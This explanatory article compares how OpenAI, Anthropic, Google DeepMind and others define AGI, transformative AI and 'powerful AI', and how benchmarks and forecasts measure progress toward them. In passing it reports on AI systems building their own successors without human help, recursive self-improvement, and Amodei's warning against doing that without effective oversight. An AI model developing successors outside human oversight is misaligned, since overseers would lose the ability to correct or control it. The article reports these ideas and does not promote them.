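# How AI developers define human-level and transformative AI, and how forecasts of it compare with results

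## What the terms mean and how definitions differ

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the common name for AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Companies, investors, forecasters and legislators use both terms for systems they expect within years or decades, but neither term has an official definition.

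When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Part of the excitement came from Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them) made of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, measured the scores and called them a major milestone, but wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The two statements therefore differ mostly because the speakers mean different things by AGI.

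### Where the terms came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a talk in 1997. Gubrud argued that self-replicating molecular factories, or any military production that advanced AI could run without people, would make a confrontation between roughly equal powers unstable, because each side would fear starting its build-up even slightly late. Few AI researchers read the paper, and the people who popularized the term had not seen it.

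Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing on broadly capable AI. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the working title was "Real AI", which he thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the phrase, but he preferred it to "strong AI", which implied that existing programs were weak and which philosophers already used for a claim about machines having minds. He also conceded that the phrase was flawed, because no real intelligence is totally general and nobody has a very clear idea of what intelligence is.

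This group wanted a term for AI with breadth, unlike the "narrow AI" of chess programs. Breadth is different from level of ability, as George Musser points out in the *Scientific American* article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. He writes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced in 2023 that AGI was already here, based on breadth alone. Agüera y Arcas now complains that many people use "AGI" to mean consciousness or superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. A forecast that AGI is two years away is therefore quite bold if the term means superintelligence, but already out of date if breadth is enough.

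"Transformative AI" has a tidier origin. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, wanted a term for the kind of AI that would matter most to his grants, whatever its resemblance to a human mind. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a short definition: AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the one that farming or industry once brought. Since that left much to judgment, he added a longer one, under which an AI system qualifies if it meets any of these descriptions:

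- It could do, unaided, everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology, and people later credit that technology as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of all wages, or both.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

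Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be a broader term than AGI. A system could transform society through a few domains and still lack many human abilities.

The short definition has spread more widely than the long one and has caused confusion. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what a change comparable to the industrial revolution would look like. Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that, in Open Philanthropy's experience, most people who encountered the short definition misunderstood it. The 2019 paper's objection applies less to the description about jobs and wages, which someone could check, at least roughly, against labour statistics.

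### Five choices in every definition

A definition of human-level AI needs to specify which work counts, which humans the system is compared with, whether it must act alone and for how long, whether it is judged by its ability or its actual effect, and who decides. Definitions often leave one or more of these questions open.

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, repeat an objection from a 2023 Google DeepMind paper that the restriction to economic value leaves out abilities that are hard to price, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence. Definitions that cover only cognitive tasks exclude physical work, so AGI could arrive with no progress in robotics. The psychologist and AI researcher Gary Marcus includes physical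 work, since one of his five proposed test tasks is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. ARC Prize defines AGI as the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", so a system that has already learned a huge number of skills would not qualify on that basis alone. Definitions that refer to "most" work also depend on how work is measured. Karnofsky allowed either a majority of jobs or a majority of wages, and the two can differ, because an AI that did the best-paid work, up to half of the world's wages, might leave most workers' jobs unaffected.

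Definitions also differ in which humans they compare machines with. Bergmann and Downie ask of the usual phrase "human-level", "Which people?" The answer varies even for a single term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which comes from surveys of AI researchers. In the version that Karnofsky quoted in 2016, an HLMI can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". In later surveys, the term means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The older wording is also odd, because a typical human cannot practise surgery. The intended comparison is presumably with a typical surgeon.

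Test designers face the same problem when they set numerical baselines. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play its games, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among players who completed it. Because this excludes people who failed the level, the baseline on hard levels reflects somewhat better performance than the ordinary participant's.

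Autonomy became a pressing issue once developers began to build agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. OpenAI's charter uses the phrase "highly autonomous" and Karnofsky uses "unaided", but neither specifies how long a system must work without help. Running time would be a poor measure of autonomy anyway, because a better agent can finish sooner. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while its predecessor took 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. Researchers instead measure a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human.

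Human-level AI is defined by what a system can do, and transformative AI by the effect it has. Under Karnofsky's short definition, AI is transformative only once it brings about a transition, so observers might be able to confirm it only in retrospect. His description about jobs instead concerns what a system can do, and a capable system may go unused. Bergmann and Downie find the same ambiguity in OpenAI's charter, which leaves unclear whether an AI "outperforms" a person at a job it could do if legal, ethical or social reasons keep it from doing that job. A system might be able to do most work years before it actually does.

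Brockman left whether AGI has arrived "up to the reader", but added "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said it no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took these remarks as a sign that the term had become marketing. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, Marcus objected to "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Marcus is right that a declaration without a definition doesn't settle whether AGI has arrived. His own list of ten criteria at least allows a check, though nobody else has to use it.

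### One model under several definitions

A model could prove new theorems and talk about any subject but still fail at an ordinary office job, losing track of requests, updating the wrong records and needing someone to step in every afternoon. Astra's launch results show a milder form of this contrast. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored 98% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Business Standard reports that it scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers workflows of many steps.

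| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: breadth | Passes | It can attempt an open-ended range of tasks, even if it does many of them badly |
| OpenAI's charter | Fails | Theorems are a small part of economically valuable work |
| HLMI, older or later wording | Fails | Most professions need the skills that it lacks |
| ARC Prize: learning any skill as efficiently as a human | Unclear | Failing at the job today does not show that it could not learn the job |
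| Karnofsky: majority of jobs or wages | Fails | It cannot do the tasks unaided |
| Karnofsky: short definition of transformative AI | Unclear | It depends on what follows from the theorems |

The imaginary model's pass in the top row is debatable. The DeepMind paper that Bergmann and Downie summarise counts a task towards a model's breadth only if the model performs it adequately, so a model that writes unreliable code gets no credit for writing code. By that standard, the imaginary model would also fail the top row.

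Transformative AI is the hardest term to apply. Karnofsky explicitly allowed for systems that speed up a few highly important areas of science but are limited elsewhere. If the theorems led to a new technology that remade the economy, the model would meet his short definition. It would still not meet the longer definition's description of an AI scientist, which requires performing all the necessary functions of the human researchers, because people would have had to run the laboratory and keep the project in order. Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other.

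### Terms of measurement and forecasting

A benchmark score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that handles the model's prompts, memory and tools. ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. In the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, the amount of reasoning mattered far less, and scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. A comparison of two models is therefore hard to interpret unless they used the same harness or the difference between their harnesses is known.

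Benchmarks also become less useful for comparing systems as scores approach the maximum. The best ARC-AGI-3 score in July 2026 was 30.16%, and by mid-November OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each had a model above 97%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model, so that models can still be compared after scores on any one test near the maximum. An ECI score is not a percentage of human ability, and no value on the scale marks AGI.

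Every such measurement has sampling error, which researchers express as a confidence interval. The method used to calculate the interval would produce a range containing the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. If a model solves 60 of 100 independent tasks, the interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so a model that solves 65 is not clearly better. The interval accounts only for sampling error, so results can still mislead if the tasks differ from real work. ARC Prize says its own games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

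The figure usually quoted from a set of forecasts is the median, the middle answer when all are put in order. It can differ a good deal from the mean, because a minority of very late answers can make the mean a decade later without changing the median. In a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, AI researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of HLMI; Karnofsky reports that the median answer was 2024 and the mean 2034. "Median" can also mean the year by which a single forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and a headline date is often the median of many such medians. Judging a forecast after its date has passed also depends on the probability attached to it. The fact that 2024 passed without HLMI is barely evidence against people who gave it a 10% chance.

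Scoring a forecast requires resolution criteria, the conditions that decide whether the event has happened. Karnofsky's description about jobs partly meets this need by fixing the list of work at 2016, so the target doesn't move as occupations change. Anyone writing a forecasting question would also have to name the wage statistics, say how close to human cost is close enough, and choose between a demonstration and years of actual use. Two forecasters who agree about the pace of AI can give very different dates just because they settled these points differently.

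## What OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers say they are building

Since 2018, OpenAI has published two definitions of AGI and a pair of milestones for AI that does AI research, and it has shown its staff a scale of five levels. Anthropic avoids the term AGI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes instead of "powerful AI", meaning systems that perform at Nobel-laureate level in most fields and work alone for hours, days or weeks. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each have their own term or threshold. Some of these descriptions are much more specific than others about which work counts, which humans the system has to beat and how much help it may have, but hardly any specify who decides whether a system qualifies.

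### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because "systems" is plural, a thousand specialised programs, each better than people at one occupation, could together meet this definition, although none of them would be general in the sense that Goertzel and his colleagues had in mind. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* has a different definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which the thousand programs would not meet. A highly intelligent system that only answered questions, and never carried out a job, could meet this second definition but not the charter's.

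"Highly autonomous" also sets no limit on how often people may intervene. In *The OpenAI Mission*, a post about a new legal structure meant to help OpenAI raise more capital, founders Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems" instead. That is a weaker requirement, since a car assembly line is automated but makes no plans. They may have intended no difference, but someone applying the definition would need to know which requirement to use.

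In OpenAI's definition, "outperform humans" could refer to quality, speed or cost. If it refers to quality alone, a system that did every job exactly as well as people, at a hundredth of the price, would not be AGI, even though it would upend the labour market. The later survey definition of high-level machine intelligence avoids this problem by requiring work that is both better and cheaper. OpenAI's definition also doesn't specify whether "humans" means average workers or the best specialists in each job.

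OpenAI did not restrict "most economically valuable work" to cognitive work, so physical jobs count, which makes the threshold much harder to reach. Suppose cognitive work earns 60% of all wages and physical work 40%. An AI that outperformed people at four-fifths of the cognitive work, measured by wages, would cover only 48% of the total. Without any progress in robotics, it would have to cover more than five-sixths of the cognitive work to pass. The phrase also has no reference year. If AI makes some kind of work very cheap, that work loses economic value, and the remaining valuable work is by definition whatever AI cannot yet do. Karnofsky avoided this problem by fixing his list of jobs at 2016.

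In *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, Goldman (2024) quoted the rule then in force, under which OpenAI's own board determined when the company had attained AGI and that decision would affect Microsoft's licence.

A promise in the charter also depends on the definition. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with too little time for safety, so it committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. It said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and that it would work out the specifics case by case. To hold OpenAI to this, an outsider would need an agreed estimate of a rival's chances, but there is no such estimate, nor an agreed reading of "most economically valuable work" on which to base one.

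OpenAI's more recent statements use the term without defining it. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), repeated the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but left out the charter's explanation of the term. Six weeks later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), listed giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI" among the company's three main goals. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that in October 2025 Altman said a personal AGI would help people at work and in everyday life and connect to ChatGPT, a browser called Atlas and future devices. That sounds like a very good assistant, whereas an AGI in the charter's sense would be a substitute for most of the workforce. Altman and Pachocki also write that automating everything is not the future they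 want. "AGI" therefore seems unlikely to mean the same thing in the charter and in "personal AGI".

### The five levels

In July 2024 OpenAI's leaders showed their staff a scale for tracking progress, which Bloomberg then reported. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the wording of the levels, to which Goldman and PYMNTS add some detail:

1. Chatbots: AI with "conversational language".
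2. Reasoners: "human-level problem-solving". OpenAI meant basic problems, solved as well as a person with a doctorate but no tools would solve them.
3. Agents: "systems that can take actions", for several days at a time, on a user's behalf.
4. Innovators: "AI that can aid in invention".
5. Organizations: "AI that can do the work of an organization".

OpenAI placed itself at level 1 and told staff that it was about to reach level 2. It planned to share the scale with investors and others outside the company.

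A scale normally measures more or less of one thing, but each of OpenAI's levels concerns something different: a skill at level 1, a comparison with educated people at level 2, a length of time at level 3, a kind of output at level 4 and an amount of labour at level 5. Systems may therefore not reach the levels in order. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. It surely aids in invention, as level 4 requires, yet it cannot hold a conversation, which is the skill at level 1. OpenAI presumably had in mind a single line of general models that gains these abilities in turn, but the levels themselves don't require a system to be general.

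Goldman pointed out that AGI is not on the list, and asked whether it would arrive at level 4, level 5 or an unlisted level 6. The charter's definition does not settle the question. An AI that ran an entire call centre would do the work of an organisation, as level 5 requires, without outperforming people at most valuable work. Conversely, an AI could meet the charter's definition by doing most individual jobs better than people, yet remain below level 5 because it could not coordinate thousands of copies of itself into a working company. Level 5 is also not "human-level" in any ordinary sense, because no single human can do the work of a large organisation.

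Axios objected that phrases such as "human-level problem solving" might be as hard to define as AGI, so that OpenAI had only replaced one vague term with others. This is fair for levels 4 and 5, since "organisation", for example, could mean a two-person bakery or a ministry. It is less fair for level 2, because examiners know roughly what to expect of someone with a doctorate, and for level 3, because "several days" gives a rough length of time. Axios also observed that the scale omits AI that acts on its own initiative. An agent at level 3 may work for days without help, but a person still chooses its task.

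Goldman also suspected a commercial motive. By claiming to be close to level 2, OpenAI could show that it was keeping up without alarming anyone by talking about AGI. The incentive was real, but she offered no other evidence for this motive.

### The research intern and the automated researcher

Asked in a livestream on 28 October 2025 when AGI would happen, Altman said that the term had become "hugely overloaded" and that AGI would be a process over a number of years. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as saying that OpenAI's goal was "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and that it would "define what that means rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". A better definition would deal with the overloading, but any single arrival date would still be partly arbitrary if AI passes humans at one skill after another over several years.

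According to The Decoder, the roadmap Pachocki presented called for an AI system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The intern would significantly accelerate human researchers, and the later system could run independent research projects. Altman wrote at the time that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, and that OpenAI might totally fail to meet its goals.

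OpenAI precisely defined the intern only when it announced, based on its own measurements, that it had built one. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, defines the intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks" and works "under human direction". Some of the tasks must be long enough to occupy a skilled researcher for a few days. This definition is more specific than the charter's, but it uses the skilled researcher only to measure task length. It does not specify how good the results must be or how often the system must succeed. It also leaves out the 2025 roadmap's number of GPUs and required degree of acceleration.

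"Under human direction" can also cover a lot of help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. This fits the definition, and human interns need steering too. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the arrangement as a layer of agents around the human researchers, who decide what needs doing and hand out bounded pieces of it. An intern's usefulness depends heavily on its error rate, which the definition does not cover. In TechRadar, John-Anthony Disotto had argued in advance that an AI intern would be useless until it was 100% accurate, since otherwise someone would have to check all its work. That standard is too strict, because nobody holds human interns to it and checking a result often takes much less time than producing it.

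OpenAI has worded the March 2028 goal in at least three ways:

| Date | What OpenAI aims for by March 2028 | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A fully autonomous AI researcher that runs independent projects | None stated |
| June 2026 | A "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research done by AI systems | Researchers work "in tandem" with the AI |
| September 2026 | An automated AI researcher that furthers progress on deep learning and alignment | Human supervision |

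(Deep learning is the technique behind today's AI models; alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) OpenAI's versions of the goal describe different targets. If, in March 2028, agents write all of OpenAI's code, run all of its experiments and draft all of its reports, while people choose every question and decide which results to pursue, that would fit the June 2026 wording well but not the October 2025 wording, because the projects would not be independent. The June version was also the most tentative, a belief that OpenAI "may" reach this point. Anyone checking the goal in 2028 should therefore say beforehand which version they mean.

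The June version also needs a unit of measurement. OpenAI sorts its agents' work into six phases proposed by Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It counts the tokens, or fragments of text, that agents produce in each phase, and by this count high-level planning is still a minimal part of their work. But a decision to abandon a project can fit into one sentence, while the code for an experiment may run to thousands of lines. Agents could therefore take over all the important decisions with the share of tokens barely changing, or produce 95% of the tokens without deciding anything.

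Even with these gaps, a research milestone is much easier to check than the charter's definition. To check whether AI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, someone would have to list the economy's work, value each part, set a human standard for every occupation and test the AI on a representative sample, including plumbing and nursing. For a research milestone, OpenAI can look at the work of one organisation, most of which happens on computers that keep records. Its researchers know what they asked for, and the outcome is often clear because the code runs or the experiment reproduces a known result. OpenAI produced its success rates by having an AI classifier judge whether agents had completed their tasks and sorting the tasks by the time a human would have needed.

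However, the figures' reliability depends on that procedure, and OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. It excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. These are probably more common in open-ended research, where it can take months to learn whether an idea was good, so excluding them may overstate the agents' performance. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or maintain infrastructure. Because the records are private, outsiders cannot repeat the analysis or easily check whether OpenAI has reached the milestone.

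A research milestone also leaves out nearly all other work. AI research suits AI unusually well, since both the materials and the results are digital and experiments need no laboratory. A system could excel at it and still be unable to run a hotel or teach a class of ten-year-olds. The milestone may nonetheless determine when AI can do that other work. Altman and Pachocki expect AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within the next few years. In the strongest version of this idea, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. If this loop takes hold, the automated researcher is the milestone that matters, and the charter's definition describes one of its later results. The milestone is much less important if the loop stalls, which OpenAI says could happen for two reasons. The tasks that are hardest to automate will take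 up a growing share of researchers' effort, and computing power may become scarcer relative to ideas.

### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei called the term AGI imprecise and burdened with "sci-fi baggage and hype". He thinks a science-fiction tone makes people take claims about AI less seriously and brings in unstated assumptions about what sort of future is desirable. He offered "powerful AI" and "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" as replacements, and the first caught on. The essay is about the five to ten years after such a system exists, so he had to define the system for readers to know when that period begins.

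Anthropic (2025) used the term again, with a shorter list of properties, when it advised the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on a national AI plan in March 2025.

| Property | Essay, October 2024 | White House submission, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Intellect | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including writing | Matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines; writing not listed |
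| Use of a computer | Everything a person working remotely can use, with more skill than the most capable humans | Everything a person doing digital work can use; no level of skill |
| Long tasks | Hours, days or weeks alone, with requests for clarification | The same, with requests for clarification and feedback |
| Physical world | No body, but control of tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | Control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools |
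| Numbers and speed | Millions of copies, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | Absent |
| Cooperation | Copies work separately or together, some perhaps specialised | Absent |

The Nobel comparison is partly figurative, since there is no Nobel Prize for programming, mathematics or engineering. Amodei gives more concrete examples, saying the system can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. His second property is more demanding than the first. The system must outperform the most capable humans in the world at anything a person can do through a computer, such as ordering materials, directing experiments, giving instructions to people and making videos. A model that matched Nobel laureates at research but was only average at bookkeeping would fail this 2024 definition, though it could meet the one in the White House submission, which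 requires the ability to use the tools but doesn't specify how well.

Amodei is far more explicit about autonomy than OpenAI's charter, but he does not say whether the "hours, days, or weeks" that tasks take are the AI's time or a person's. If the model works at ten times human speed, a task that takes it one week would take a person ten. He also gives no reliability figure. In January 2026 he cited an assessment by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, which found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. Amodei does not say whether a model that finished half of its week-long tasks would count as powerful AI. It probably would not, since a smart employee who failed half of their assignments would not keep the job.

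The number of copies and their speed are unusual things to put in a definition of intelligence, because they depend on how many chips a company has as well as on how good its model is. A model with all the other properties would not be powerful AI in the 2024 sense if it were too expensive to run more than a thousand copies. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people, and Amodei includes both properties because his predictions rely on that much labour. He argues, for instance, that the most important discoveries in biology could come at least ten times faster if there were many more talented researchers. He summed up the list as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The White House submission keeps this phrase but drops the number of copies and their speed.

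Amodei defines powerful AI by its abilities rather than its effects, as Altman does with his automated researcher. Amodei expects even a country of geniuses to be limited by the speed at which cells and animals grow, a lack of data in some fields, the chaotic nature of some systems, and the slow pace at which laws and habits change. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he adds that many of the social consequences may come a few years after the technology. He can therefore consistently predict that AI may be more capable than everyone within one to two years and that it will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years. Powerful AI could also exist for some time before any AI meets Karnofsky's short definition of transformative AI.

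An AI could be capable of weeks of unsupervised work, and so meet Amodei's definition, even if nobody permitted it to work that way. Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Amodei denied that he favoured handing political decisions to AI. He distinguished automating a task, such as driving a car or writing a program from start to finish, from transferring power over society. He also warned against letting Claude develop its own successors without effective human oversight.

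Anthropic has said several times when it expects powerful AI, with varying degrees of certainty. In October 2024 Amodei wrote that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic wrote that it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but also stated without qualification that it would be built during the current administration, which ends in January 2029. On its website, Anthropic summarised the submission as "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" and attributed this to Amodei's essay, which had given 2026 only as the earliest possible date. Anthropic's definition of powerful AI had also become less demanding between the essay and the summary.

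In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei returned to the original definition, repeating all six properties almost word for word. Fortune (2026), reporting on the essay in January, highlighted his estimate that such systems might arrive within one to two years. Amodei hedged that estimate. He saw a decent chance of powerful AI in that time, a very strong chance in the next few years, and some possibility that it was considerably further away. He mainly extrapolates from scaling laws, the observation that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training. He adds that AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up work on the next model, and that AI may be one to two years from building its own successor without human help.

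In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, Amodei shortened the definition of powerful AI to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He wrote that it was likely if the scaling laws continued "for only a year or two longer", which meant roughly the middle of 2027 to the middle of 2028. The January forecast of one to two years had meant early 2027 to early 2028, so the predicted dates had moved back by about as much time as had passed. Five months is too short a time to make much of this, and Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two, though that margin is as long as the forecast itself.

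The June statement also shows that a claim made in one company's terms is hard to translate into another's. A rival likely to succeed within a year or two very nearly meets the condition in OpenAI's charter for OpenAI to stop competing and help. However, Amodei's claim was about powerful AI, depended on the scaling laws, and came from the rival itself. Powerful AI has no body, so it might not meet OpenAI's standard of outperforming humans at most valuable work if physical work counts for enough. It might also meet that standard easily by designing the robots it needed, which Amodei suggests it could do in theory. OpenAI would have to decide whether powerful AI met its standard, and whether Anthropic was value-aligned and safety-conscious enough for OpenAI to help it.

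### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, reserves the term AGI for a system that has all the cognitive abilities humans have. He uses the full range of human abilities as the standard because, he argues, the human brain is the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible. Requiring all of them is much stricter than OpenAI's "most". A system that already did most of the world's office work would not qualify if it had a single lasting gap, such as an inability to go on learning from experience. His definition is less demanding than OpenAI's charter in another respect, because it does not include manual labour.

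Meta and Microsoft prefer the term "superintelligence", and each adds an adjective that carries most of the meaning. In a public letter in July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described "personal superintelligence" as AI that knows its user well and helps that person pursue their own goals. He contrasted it with a central system that automates all valuable work. His description says whom the AI serves but doesn't specify a level of ability that could be tested. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, made a similar argument in a November 2026 essay. According to Exame, he wrote that AI should expand human autonomy, and that people who treat superintelligence as inevitable, with safety as the only open problem, overlook other choices about the future. In practice, Meta's goal is so similar to OpenAI's "personal AGI" that the distinction between AGI and superintelligence seems to make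 no difference.

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, introduced the term "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025 for very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He wants such systems to stay within limits and concentrate on particular problems, with medical diagnosis as a leading example. His definition includes restraint, whereas OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous. A system that beat every doctor at diagnosis but could do nothing else might count as a humanist superintelligence, although it would be narrow AI by the standards of the people who coined "artificial general intelligence".

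xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, states its purpose as understanding the universe, which is a use for advanced AI and not a threshold. Musk has been more definite in interviews. In 2024 he took AGI to mean AI smarter than the smartest human and expected it within about two years. That bar is well above the charter's, since a system could outperform ordinary workers at most jobs long before it surpassed the best human mind.

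## Scales and tests that grade how general a system is

OpenAI's charter and Amodei's essay each set a threshold that a system either meets or misses. Several groups of researchers have instead proposed scales, which might rate a system as outperforming 90% of skilled adults or as 57% of the way to AGI. A scale can show progress long before any system reaches a threshold, but its designers have to choose what to test, which people to compare the system with and how to combine the results.

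### Google DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by performance (how well they do a task) and generality (how wide a range of tasks they can do). Co-author Shane Legg had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" two decades earlier. The table shows the paper's grid, with its 2023 examples as reproduced on the blog Zbigatron.

| Level of performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
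|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Calculator software | Human workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human) | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults) | Siri; language models at short essays and simple code | None yet |
| 3: Expert (at least the 90th percentile) | The image generators Imagen and Dall-E 2 | None yet |
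| 4: Virtuoso (at least the 99th percentile) | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman (better than all humans) | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

From level 2 upwards, systems are compared with people who have the relevant skill. A competent translation system has to match the median translator, who translates far better than most people. This avoids the problem with "a typical human" in the older survey wording.

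A general system qualifies for a level only if it reaches that level on most tasks, so ChatGPT could be competent at short essays but only emerging overall. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that, by this standard, systems of about 2024 were still at level 1. Because level 1 is called "Emerging AGI", someone could have cited the grid in 2023 to claim that AGI had arrived, and such a claim means little without the level number.

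According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Morris and colleagues designed the grid to judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it or whether it has been deployed. They also want tests to resemble tasks that matter in real life. They don't require physical abilities, but consider a system more general if it has them.

DeepMind's scheme grades autonomy separately from performance, on a scale that runs from a tool under a person's full control to an agent that works alone. A hospital could use an expert-level system only for second opinions, and the system would still be rated expert-level. Grading autonomy separately also makes risks easier to describe, because a system that is harmless as an adviser can be dangerous when it controls a bank account. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, makes autonomy part of its definition of AGI.

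According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that the grid treats generality as a choice between narrow and general. They proposed five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied they are. This is an improvement for systems in the middle, such as one that can do all of a law firm's paperwork but nothing else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the grid's percentiles need more specification and that there is no fixed procedure for revising its levels or choosing the benchmarks, which leaves both largely to Google DeepMind. Finding a system's level would also take a lot of work, because someone would have to draw up a representative list of tasks and then test skilled adults on each of them, from tax advice to writing songs.

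### Ten cognitive faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg and Morris also co-wrote, lists the mental abilities people use to do tasks, rather than the tasks themselves. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

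To rate a system, testers would give it many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Testers would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile would show the percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty.

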